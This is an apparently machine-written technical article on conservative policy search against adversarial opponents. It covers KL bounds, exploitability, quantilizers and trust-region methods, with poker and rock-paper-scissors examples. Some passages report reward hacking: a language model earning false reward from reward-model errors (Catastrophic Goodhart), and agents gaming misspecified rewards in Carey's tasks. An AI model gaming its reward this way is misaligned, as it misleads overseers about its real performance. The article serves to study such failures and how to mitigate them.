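# Conservative policy search against adversarial opponents: keeping a learner near a safe baseline

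## A learner, a safe baseline and an opponent who wants it to lose

Conservative policy search is a family of methods for improving a decision-making program while keeping it close to behaviour its designers already trust. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It starts with a baseline policy that plays acceptably, which the designers have either tested at length or proved can do only so badly. A learning algorithm then searches for changes that would improve its results. In many applications, the main worry is that these changes rest on too little data. An opponent adds another worry, because it benefits from the program's mistakes and will look for any weakness the changes introduce.

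Suppose a poker program breaks even against strong players and wins slowly against weak ones. It detects that its current opponent folds too often, so it could bluff more and win faster. But a program that bluffs too much loses to anyone who calls, and the opponent could start calling at any time. The opponent may even have folded early on to encourage the program to bluff.

### The game and its worst case

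Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. The learner's expected payoff is u(π, σ) when it plays policy π and the opponent plays strategy σ. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for what game theorists call a "strategy" (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

A best response to a given σ is a policy that makes u(π, σ) as large as possible. There is always a best response that does not randomise at all, which already hints at trouble, since an opponent can learn to anticipate a player who never varies. The worst-case value of a policy is its expected payoff against the opponent strategy that is worst for it, min_σ u(π, σ). The value of the game, v, is the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach:

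v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a well-chosen opponent strategy can hold the learner to exactly v. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also has the highest possible worst-case value, so it guarantees the learner at least v against any opponent. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, an equilibrium policy need not have the highest worst-case value, and this guarantee can fail.

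Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other policy. A policy whose exploitability is at most ε is ε-safe. The measure is coarse because it accounts only for the worst opponent, not for how likely anyone is to meet that opponent. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one beatable line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

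### Rock-paper-scissors as a running example

Let a win pay +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The baseline plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. It earns exactly 0 a round on average whatever the opponent does, so it is an equilibrium policy, and the value of the game is 0. (Playing it takes real randomness, and some players lack that: Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that none of six language models could reliably produce prescribed probabilities without an external random-number tool.)

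Suppose the learner's opponent model, its estimate of how the opponent plays, is rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against that opponent, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25, so the best response is to play paper every round. If the model is right, the learner earns 0.25 a round more than the baseline, but if the opponent switches to scissors, the learner loses 1 a round. Always playing paper therefore has a worst-case value of −1 and an exploitability of 1, the worst possible in this game.

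If the model holds with probability q and the opponent otherwise plays scissors, always playing paper earns an expected 0.25q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.8. The learner cannot determine q from past rounds alone, because the opponent decides when to switch.

The learner can also go part of the way. Rock 25%, paper 50%, scissors 25% earns 0.0625 a round if the model is right and loses 0.25 a round to constant scissors. Both figures are a quarter of those for constant paper. (Other departures from the baseline get a better rate.)

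### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Many conservative methods limit how far the learner's policy π may move from the baseline π₀, so they need a measure of distance. One such measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of actions. For the half-paper policy above, the probabilities differ from one third by 1/12, 1/6 and 1/12, so the total variation is 1/6, or about 0.167.

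KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each action by how often the learner takes it:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

For the half-paper policy, this is 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.75, or about 0.059 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Constant paper is much further from the baseline, at ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence from the learner to the baseline is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the baseline never takes, but dropping one of the baseline's actions leaves it finite.

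In a game with many situations, the usual formula averages the divergence over the situations the learner reaches, as in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022). Against an opponent, the learner doesn't fully control this average, because the opponent's choices also affect which situations come up.

Neither measure depends on the payoffs. By both measures, a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each is as far from the baseline as the half-paper policy. It also has the same worst-case loss, 0.25, but its expected payoff against the opponent the learner believes it faces is zero.

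### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Research papers use the word "adversarial" for three different set-ups, and a guarantee proved in one need not hold in another.

A *strategic opponent* is another player that chooses its own actions and wants the learner to lose. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies such an opponent in a Markov game, where play moves from state to state and both players' actions affect the learner's reward and the next state. The opponent has unlimited computing power and picks its policy for each episode knowing the learner's current policy and all its earlier ones.

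A *worst-case environment model* needs no other player. The designer specifies a set of plausible models of how the world responds to actions, then judges each policy by its lowest expected return over the set. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses separate sets for transitions and rewards, each with its own limit on how far it may deviate from a nominal model. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, also disturbs what the learner observes and the actions it sends.

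Researchers often recast this problem as a zero-sum game against an imagined player who picks the disturbance, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does. This player only partly resembles a strategic opponent. The uncertainty set limits its choices, which may make it weaker than a human rival. But it is also freer in one respect, because a common assumption lets the worst model vary independently for every pair of state and action. A poker player, by contrast, must act the same way in all situations that look identical to that player because of the hidden cards.

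With a *worst-case reward or cost*, only the payoffs change, and the world responds to actions as before. In *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), the adversary may fix the whole sequence of reward functions before the first episode, so it cannot react to the learner. Brekelmans and colleagues show that subtracting a KL penalty from the learner's objective amounts to hedging against an imagined adversary that alters the rewards within a limited set. Their result does not cover an opponent that can do anything else. This category can also overlap with that of strategic opponents. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021), the adversary acts only through payoffs, but it chooses each round's losses in light of the learner's earlier policies and gains what the learner loses.

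In one round of rock-paper-scissors, a change in the opponent's strategy is equivalent to a change in rewards, because it affects only the learner's expected payoffs. The payoffs for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 0.25 and −0.25 under the model, and 1, −1 and 0 once the opponent has switched to scissors. In poker the two kinds of change differ greatly, because an opponent who raises or folds also changes which decisions the learner will face next.

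### Best responses in real poker

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested the idea behind constant paper in a much larger game, two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. The game was too large for them to compute a true best response, so they computed an approximation, which they called a frequentist best response. They watched a target program play, typically for 5 million hands, against a trivial opponent that called and raised at random. They counted how often the target took each action in each class of similar situations, and assumed that it would call wherever they had no observations. Then they computed the best response to this model in a simplified version of the game.

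They did this for seven target programs and played each reply against all seven and against CFR5, a program that approximates an equilibrium. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is the fixed stake of the early betting rounds. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Against its own target | Worst result against the eight | Average over the eight |
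|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| Reply to PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | −14 |
| Reply to A60 | 2170 | −701 | −142 |
| Reply to A80 | 1048 | −557 | −148 |
| Reply to S1239 | 106 | −89 | 3 |
| Reply to S1399 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
| Reply to S2298 | 33 | −50 | 2 |
| CFR5 (no target) | – | 0 | 56 |

Every reply beat the program it targeted, some by huge margins. The reply to PsOpti4 won 137 against it, though nobody had previously beaten PsOpti4 by more than 75. That reply lost to all seven other programs, averaging −129 overall and about −167 without the win over PsOpti4. CFR5, which did not model any opponent, lost to none of them and averaged 56.

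The oddest results are against A60, a poor program that came from a failed experiment. The right reply beats it by more than 2000, and CFR5 beats it by 93 without trying to exploit it, yet all six replies to other programs lost to it. Replies did carry over somewhat between S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long their makers ran the same algorithm, but the reply to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for S1239's own reply.

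None of these opponents was trying to punish the replies, so the table understates the danger. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the worst case exactly in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough to search in full. The most exploitable strategy they plotted was the full best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium. It could lose 3.01 chips a hand, compared with about 6.1 for the worst possible strategy. It is so exploitable because many actions are almost equally good near equilibrium, and a best response puts all its probability on one of them.

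Li and Huang also built the baiting opponent of the opening example. It played with a strong, visible bias until the learner had moved to exploit it, then switched to a best response. A learner with no limit on its exploitability lost 1.25 chips a hand. So an opponent model can be wrong because of deliberate deception as well as too little data.

"Near-equilibrium" also needs caution. Nobody could compute exact exploitability in limit hold'em until 2011. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports the first measurements for seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition, most of them attempts at an equilibrium. In the same units as the table, the least exploitable could lose 135 a hand and the most exploitable 422, while a strong professional hopes to win about 50. These weaknesses did not show up in direct matches. Two of the programs finished within a few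 thousandths of each other head to head, although one could lose 135 and the other 300. Likewise, CFR5's good average over eight programs does not prove that its worst case is good.

### Gain and loss

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, argue that neither average return nor exploitability is enough on its own to evaluate an agent. They score agents on both, in matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 bots, mostly old tournament entries. Uniform play returns 0 and is barely exploitable. Always playing paper returns −614 on average and loses 999 to its worst opponent. Greenberg, a bot that won one of the original tournaments, returns 288 and loses fewer than 4 to its worst opponent. An opponent built to beat a particular agent might exploit it more than any bot in the pool does, but Greenberg shows that a player can exploit weak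 opponents heavily without becoming an easy target for the rest of the pool.

Every conservative method trades off the gain against the expected opponent and the loss against the worst opponent. If σ̂ is the opponent model, the gain is u(π, σ̂) − u(π₀, σ̂), which is how much more the learner earns than the baseline if the model is right. The loss is v − min_σ u(π, σ), the exploitability of the policy the learner actually plays. Constant paper has a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 1, while the baseline has 0 for both. Johanson observes that this tradeoff need not be linear, and that a small sacrifice in the worst case can sometimes greatly improve expected performance.

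## What closeness to the baseline guarantees against any opponent

Limiting a learner's KL divergence from the baseline also limits how much worse than the baseline it can do against any opponent, even though KL divergence doesn't depend on payoffs. If the learner's action probabilities stay near the baseline's at every decision, most of the games it plays are games the baseline could easily have played, so the average results cannot differ much. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves the version below for a poker program that adapts to its opponent within a fixed KL budget, though the ideas behind the proof are decades old.

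### From divergence to lost payoff

A trajectory τ records everything that happens in a game, or in a session of several games: the cards, the opponent's actions and the learner's actions, in order. Write h_t for the history before the learner's t-th decision and a_t for the action it then takes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor:

P_π(τ) = (chance factors) × (opponent's factors) × Π_t π(a_t | h_t)

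Now let the baseline play the same game against the same opponent. The chance factors and the opponent's factors stay as they were. Dividing one probability by the other cancels them and leaves only the learner's own choices:

ln( P_π(τ) / P_π₀(τ) ) = Σ_t ln( π(a_t | h_t) / π₀(a_t | h_t) )

Averaging both sides over the learner's play gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories. The right side becomes the expected sum of the KL divergences at the learner's separate decisions. Suppose that sum is at most B along every path of play. Then its average is at most B too, and so is the divergence between trajectories. (In a game with hidden cards the learner sees only part of h_t, but the algebra is the same.)

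Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √(B/2). Pinsker proved a weaker form. According to Canonne (2022), Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best possible constant.

The last step brings in the payoffs. Let the total return of a trajectory lie between −U and U. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and moving probability from the best outcome to the worst costs at most 2U per unit. So for any opponent strategy σ,

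|u(π, σ) − u(π₀, σ)| ≤ 2U × √(B/2) = U√(2B)

With B = 0.02, for example, the learner can do at most 0.2U worse or better than the baseline, since the inequality limits the difference in both directions. A small B therefore prevents large gains against weak opponents as well as large losses against strong ones.

U is the most the learner could win or lose over the play that the budget B covers. If B is the budget for a session of 1,000 hands, U is the largest possible win or loss over all 1,000 hands.

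### Why the opponent drops out

The derivation does not restrict the opponent's factors, which can depend on the entire history, including every action the learner has taken. The bound therefore covers an opponent that studies the learner, baits it and then switches strategy, and the learner does not need a model of the opponent.

The cancellation requires the opponent to follow the same rule whether it faces the learner or the baseline, which Hu and colleagues list among their conditions. An opponent that had read the learner's code could violate this condition by choosing one strategy for the learner and another for the baseline. The learner's earnings might then fall more than U√(2B) below what the baseline would have earned.

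The guarantee on worst-case value survives even then. Let σ* be the opponent strategy that is worst for the learner. Then

min_σ u(π, σ) = u(π, σ*) ≥ u(π₀, σ*) − U√(2B) ≥ min_σ u(π₀, σ) − U√(2B)

The first inequality is the bound applied to σ*, and the second holds because the baseline does at least as well against σ* as against its own worst opponent. Exploitability therefore rises by at most U√(2B). A learner that starts from an equilibrium policy is ε-safe with ε = U√(2B). If the baseline has exploitability 0.3, the guarantee is only 0.3 + U√(2B), so staying close to a weak baseline preserves its weaknesses. For this reason, Hu and colleagues treat their result as a certificate about deviation from the baseline and measure exploitability separately.

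### The bound in rock-paper-scissors

Take a learner that plays the uniform baseline 90% of the time and paper the other 10%. Its probabilities are 0.3 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.3 for scissors, and its KL divergence from the baseline is

0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.0097

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so U = 1 and the bound is √(2 × 0.0097), or about 0.139 a round. The true worst case is an opponent who always plays scissors, against whom the learner loses an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10 a round. The table adds two policies from the previous section, whose opponent model put extra weight on rock.

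| Policy | KL divergence | Loss the bound allows | True worst-case loss | Gain if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% uniform, 10% paper | 0.0097 | 0.139 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Half-paper (75% uniform, 25% paper) | 0.059 | 0.343 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Constant paper | 1.10 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The bound is about 40% too high in the top two rows, mostly because the factor 2U covers the worst case, in which all the probability that moves goes from a win to a loss. Against scissors, only half the extra probability on paper comes from rock, which would have won. The other half comes from scissors, which would have drawn. Pinsker's inequality adds little to the gap, since using the exact total variation of the 10% mixture, 0.067, would still give a bound of 0.133.

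The square root comes from the problem itself, not from a loose proof. Between the first row and the second, the share of paper in the mixture and the loss both grow 2.5 times, while the KL divergence grows about six times. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that, for small departures, the least KL divergence that can produce a given total variation is proportional to the square of that total variation. Making the loss ten times smaller therefore requires making B a hundred times smaller. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% of U requires a B of 0.00005.

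### Long games and large budgets

A simpler rule limits the KL divergence to δ at each decision. If no path contains more than H decisions, the sum never exceeds Hδ, and the bound becomes

U√(2Hδ)

For 50 decisions with δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss is U, or half the range between the best and worst results. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1U over the same 50 decisions, δ must be 0.0001. Keeping the same bound in a longer game requires reducing δ in inverse proportion to the number of decisions.

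Applying Pinsker's inequality to each decision and adding the resulting bounds would give a much looser bound. If no two payoffs differ by more than 2U, that bound is UH√(2δ), or about 7U in the same example. Adding the divergences first and taking the square root once replaces H with √H. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) has the same square-root dependence, √n, for n independent draws. The chain rule for KL divergence extends it to decisions that depend on earlier events.

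Bounding the loss round by round gives a tighter result when rounds do not affect each other's payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the learner plays the 10% mixture for 206 rounds. The divergences add up to 2.0, and the session bound is 412 points, the full difference between losing every round and winning every round. The one-round bound of 0.139 holds in each round whatever came before, so the total loss is at most about 29 points (in fact, at most 20.6). The bound is therefore best applied to the shortest stretch of play whose payoff does not depend on the rest. In poker that might be a hand, but not a single bet, because a bet changes the decisions that follow.

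At B = 2 the bound reaches 2U and becomes vacuous. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for divergences this large. In terms of return it gives

|u(π, σ) − u(π₀, σ)| ≤ 2U√(1 − e^(−B))

This bound on the loss never reaches 2U, but it comes close, at 1.86U for B = 2 and 1.993U for B = 5. It is tighter than Pinsker's inequality only when B is above about 1.59, where both bounds already allow a loss of nearly 1.8U, so it rarely helps when the goal is a safe policy. It does show that the two trajectory distributions always overlap. A variant by Tsybakov puts the overlap at no less than e^(−B)/2, which is about 7% at B = 2 and 0.3% at B = 5.

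### Why an average over training is not enough

The bound holds only if the sum of divergences stays below B on every path. Training algorithms commonly control the average divergence over the situations that come up in training, which is a weaker condition.

A small average divergence from the baseline keeps the learner's average return close to the baseline's against the opponents used to measure it. The chain rule uses only the expected sum of divergences when the learner plays a particular opponent, so if that sum averages 0.01 across the training opponents, the learner's average return against them is within U√0.02 of the baseline's. But a different opponent steers play into different situations, where the average divergence may be far higher.

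Suppose a certain state comes up once in 10,000 training games, and the learner's KL divergence there is 5. This is a drastic change, which could mean that the learner now always takes an action the baseline took once in 148 visits. Yet the state adds only 5/10,000 = 0.0005 to the average per game, which is 5% of a limit of 0.01. If the learner matched the baseline everywhere else, the bound computed from this average would allow a loss of about 0.03U.

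An opponent who can force that state faces the full 5 in every game. In poker, a bet of an odd size that the training opponents hardly ever made may be enough to force it. The bound for B = 5 allows a loss of 1.993U, more than sixty times the figure from the training average. Training is unlikely to correct this, since even the worst possible mistake in that state lowers the average training result by only 0.0002U. A state that never comes up in training is even worse, because nothing the learner does there affects the average.

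A limit on every path is stricter than necessary for the worst-case guarantee. It is enough to keep the expected sum of divergences below B against the opponent that maximizes it. In a small game, a designer can find that opponent with an ordinary best-response calculation, using divergence instead of payoff. But the learner can enforce the per-path limit during play without knowing anything about the opponent. It subtracts the divergence at each decision from a running budget and returns to the baseline when the budget runs out, as the program in *SafeAdapt-Poker* does.

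### Rare events under KL limits and likelihood-ratio caps

Even when it applies to every path, a limit on KL divergence protects poorly against rare disasters. Raising a tiny probability ε to a larger but still small p requires a KL divergence of about p ln(p/ε) − p nats. If a disaster has probability one in a million under the baseline, a KL limit of 0.1 therefore allows its probability to reach about 1.2%, roughly 12,000 times higher. A lower baseline probability helps little, because ε enters the formula only through a logarithm. An event with baseline probability one in a billion can still rise to about 0.7%.

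The payoff bound still holds in such cases, but it grows with U. If the disaster causes a loss of a million units, U is at least that large, and a guarantee of U√0.2 is too loose to be useful. The baseline's expected loss from the disaster is 1 unit, while the learner's may be nearly 12,000.

The problem becomes extreme when payoffs are unlimited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this in language models trained on a reward that is learned from human judgements and so contains errors. Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the model near a baseline. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high measured reward but are no more useful than the baseline. These policies shift a little probability onto outputs whose reward is wildly overestimated. As the outputs get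 rarer, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of their rarity but the error grows faster, so the learner can keep shrinking the shift while the false reward rises. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to real improvement. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though they doubt that all future ones will be. In most games the rules limit the payoffs, so the false reward can't grow without bound, but the 12,000-fold increase is still possible.

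A likelihood-ratio cap deals with rare events directly. Under a cap of 2, the learner may make no action more than twice as probable as the baseline does, so an event that depends on one decision goes from one in a million to two in a million at most. For longer play, the cap has to apply to the product of the ratios along each path. The chance factors and the opponent's factors cancel as they did before, so if the product never exceeds C, then

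P_π(E) ≤ C × P_π₀(E)

for every event E and every opponent. Suppose a baseline loses at most 1% of its games whoever it plays. With C = 2, the learner loses at most 2%. With a KL limit of 0.1, its losses could rise to about 8%.

But a cap is a weak restraint on ordinary play. If the baseline plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a cap of 3 forbids nothing, and the learner can play paper every time. A cap of 2 allows a total variation of up to one half, and so a loss of up to U, while the KL limit of 0.1 allows a loss of only 0.45U. Caps work best when the baseline rarely fails, because a cap of 2 only keeps the learner's failure rate within twice the baseline's, which is no protection if the baseline only breaks even.

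Caps on individual decisions also multiply over a sequence. If the learner may make each action up to twice as likely as the baseline does, it can make a sequence of 20 actions up to 2²⁰ times as likely. That is just over a million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million sequence into a near certainty. To keep the whole sequence at most twice as likely, the learner may make each action only about 3.5% more likely than the baseline does.

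### Quantilizers

If a cap is the right restraint, the next problem is to find the best policy that obeys it. Jessica Taylor solved this in 2015 with the quantilizer, proposed as a safer design for AI systems whose stated goal leaves out some of what their operators care about. A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by estimated payoff. It keeps the best ones until their baseline probabilities add up to q, splitting the last action if necessary, and then picks among them in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1 it chooses at random from the top tenth of what the baseline would do. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser over the actions the baseline sometimes takes.

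In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best move under the opponent model, rock is second and scissors is last. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 keeps all of paper's one-third baseline probability and half of rock's, so it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It gains 0.167 a round if the model is right, and its worst-case loss is 0.333. Its ratio of gain to worst-case loss is twice that of the half-paper policy.

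Taylor's cost bound concerns harm that the estimated payoffs leave out. Let c(a) be an unknown cost of action a, never negative. The quantilizer takes each action with probability at most π₀(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over the actions gives

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. It is enough that the baseline seldom incurs the cost, and nobody needs to know what the cost is or which actions carry it.

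The optimality theorem states that the q-quantilizer has the highest estimated payoff of any policy that meets the same cost bound for every possible cost function. Conversely, any policy that meets this bound must respect a likelihood-ratio cap of 1/q, because if it took some action a with probability above π₀(a)/q, an adversary could put the whole cost on that action and break the bound. The q-quantilizer maximizes estimated payoff by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out.

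Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorems as a guarantee on total performance. Let r(a) be the estimated payoff, and suppose the baseline's expected hidden cost is at most k. The quantilizer then achieves at least

E_π[r] − k/q

and no other policy with the same highest likelihood ratio can guarantee more. A policy that takes any action the baseline never takes has no guarantee at all, because the hidden cost of that action could be anything. The same goes for a learner that maximises a weighted sum of payoff and likeness to the baseline and ends up on a single action in a continuous range, where every exact action has baseline probability zero.

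The best q depends on how much hidden cost the baseline might have. If the rock-paper-scissors example includes an unknown cost that averages k under the baseline, constant paper gives the best guarantee when k is below 1/12. Between 1/12 and 1/4, the best choice is q = 2/3, which splits play equally between paper and rock. Above 1/4, it is best to stay with the baseline, because no estimated gain in this game is worth multiplying so large a cost.

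### When imitation or plain optimisation does better

All of this assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to b, a baseline may look harmless because its benefits offset its harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey shows that the guarantee then falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 that is nine times b, so even modest hidden benefits can cancel the guarantee. MIRI describes the same weakness, noting that quantilizers do badly when the baseline's ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

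A strategic opponent creates this situation when it leaves the strategy that the learner's model predicts, because some actions become worse than estimated and others better. In rock-paper-scissors the uniform baseline earns zero either way, so k = 0, but an action can be up to 1.25 better than the model predicts (scissors, if the opponent switches to constant paper). For q = 1/2 the guarantee is 0.167 − 1.25 = −1.083, which is below the worst payoff in the game, while the policy's actual worst case is −0.333. The theorem is true here but useless, and a designer would do better to compute the policy's worst-case value directly.

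Carey also finds two situations in which a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is the wrong choice. In one, hidden costs cannot exceed some limit L, but hidden benefits are unlimited. The plain optimiser is then guaranteed at least its highest estimated payoff minus L, and the imitator at least the baseline's estimated payoff minus k. No intermediate policy guarantees more than the better of these two. Such a policy partly copies the baseline and partly departs from it, and an adversary can impose the full cost L on the part that departs while adding benefits elsewhere to keep the baseline's average hidden cost unchanged. Optimising is therefore the better choice when L is small, and imitating when k is much smaller than L and there is little to gain.

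When neither costs nor benefits are bounded, only exact imitation of the baseline guarantees anything. A learner that departs from the baseline at all takes some action more often than the baseline does and another less often. The adversary can put a huge cost on the first action and a benefit on the second, chosen so that the baseline's average performance stays the same. By increasing both, the adversary can make the learner's expected performance arbitrarily bad.

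Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differs from the true one. In the first, a car has to climb out of a valley, but the stated reward is how far right it is, so an optimiser parks on the right-hand slope short of the goal. In the second, a one-legged robot earns stated reward for leaning forward, so an optimiser leans until it falls over. In the third, a pinball game, an optimiser can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, which the designer does not want. Human players supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games for the three tasks, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the games with the highest stated reward.

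The quantilizers beat the plain optimisers on true performance in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the hidden effects were purely harmful, so that Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs had only a sample of the baseline's behaviour and only approximated the policy in the theorem. The sample was also small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. None of the three tasks had an opponent. *Quantilization*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and these results don't contradict that description.

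### Quantilizing many decisions

For the same q, quantilizing each decision in a sequence separately gives a weaker guarantee than quantilizing the whole sequence at once. With two rounds and q = 1/8, quantilizing the pair of actions together multiplies the expected harm by at most 8, while quantilizing each round separately can multiply it by 64 if the harm occurs only when both actions come from the top eighth.

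Taylor illustrates the danger with a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the baseline does each with probability one half. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as software. Even if the learner can be at most twice as likely as the baseline to take either action, it can choose each trade with certainty. Over a million trades, it can therefore write any file, including one the baseline would almost never produce.

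Quantilizing each round separately is safe if the costs of the rounds add up, because each round then costs at most 1/q times what it would under the baseline, and so does the total. Vanessa Kosoy built on this idea to extend quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes, in which the learner's actions also affect which state comes next. In her version the unknown cost is a penalty in the reward function, so it accumulates step by step. She showed that the best policy under this constraint need not remember the past, that it can use the same rule at every time step when later rewards are discounted geometrically, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Additive cost is a strong assumption against a strategic opponent, who can watch for patterns and punish a combination of actions even if each action alone would have been harmless.

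## Why small policy updates are not enough in a game

The limits in the previous section all apply to the learner's distance from a fixed baseline. The best-known conservative algorithms in reinforcement learning instead limit how far each update may move the learner from its own previous policy. In a fixed environment, this guarantees that performance never falls from one update to the next. But against an opponent, a learner can obey the same rule at every update and still end up with the most exploitable policy in the game.

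### Conservative policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the best-looking action in every state. With exact estimates the switch never hurts. With approximate ones, the new policy may be better in most states and much worse in a few, and it may steer the learner into those few. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed moving only part of the way:

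π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

Here π is the current policy, π′ is the proposed one, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. At each decision the learner follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise.

Their analysis uses the advantage A_π(s, a), which is how much the learner gains by taking action a in state s and then going back to π, compared with following π throughout. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of advantages:

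J(π̃) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[A_π(s, a)], with s and a drawn from the play of π̃

J is the expected return, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and R, the largest reward for a single step. To prove the lemma, they add and subtract the old policy's value at every state along the new policy's path, then group the terms into advantages. The equation is exact, but it averages over the states the new policy visits, and the learner has data only from the old policy.

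The mixture keeps this mismatch small. Until the learner first follows π′, it is in states that the old policy would have reached anyway, so the estimated advantage is correct. Errors come from following π′ again later, after an earlier departure has changed where the learner is. Two departures have a probability of order α², so the gain grows in proportion to α while the error grows with its square:

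J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) )

Ā is the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute expected advantage of π′ in any single state. If Ā is positive, a small enough step always increases the return. Replacing ε with R gives a safe step size of α = (1 − γ)Ā/4R and an improvement of at least Ā²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and Ā = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the learner follows π′ at one decision in 400, and the return rises by at least 0.00125.

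The algorithm stops when it can no longer find a policy with a worthwhile advantage. If the procedure that proposes new policies is accurate to within e, the algorithm stops within 72R²/e² rounds, however many states there are. The quality of the final policy depends on which states the learner has practised in, so Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can restart play from a wide spread of states, including ones its current policy rarely reaches.

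### Trust region policy optimisation

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because every update adds another policy to the mix. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any new policy by replacing α with the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state. Since squared total variation never exceeds KL divergence, they obtained

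J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × max_s KL(π_old, π_new), with C = 4γε/(1 − γ)²

L(π_new) is the old policy's return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, added up over the states that the old policy visits. ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action, and returns are discounted. The KL divergence here weights actions by the old policy's probabilities, the reverse of the order used so far, but for small steps the two orders give nearly the same number. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return, so a learner that maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse.

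In practice the penalty is far too large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 costs 396. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and no step of that size could carry a guarantee. Schulman and colleagues made three changes to get a usable algorithm:

- They replaced the penalty with a KL limit δ on each update, which they set at 0.01.
- They limited the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. They call this a heuristic approximation.
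- They left out the error in estimating advantages, which Kakade and Langford had included.

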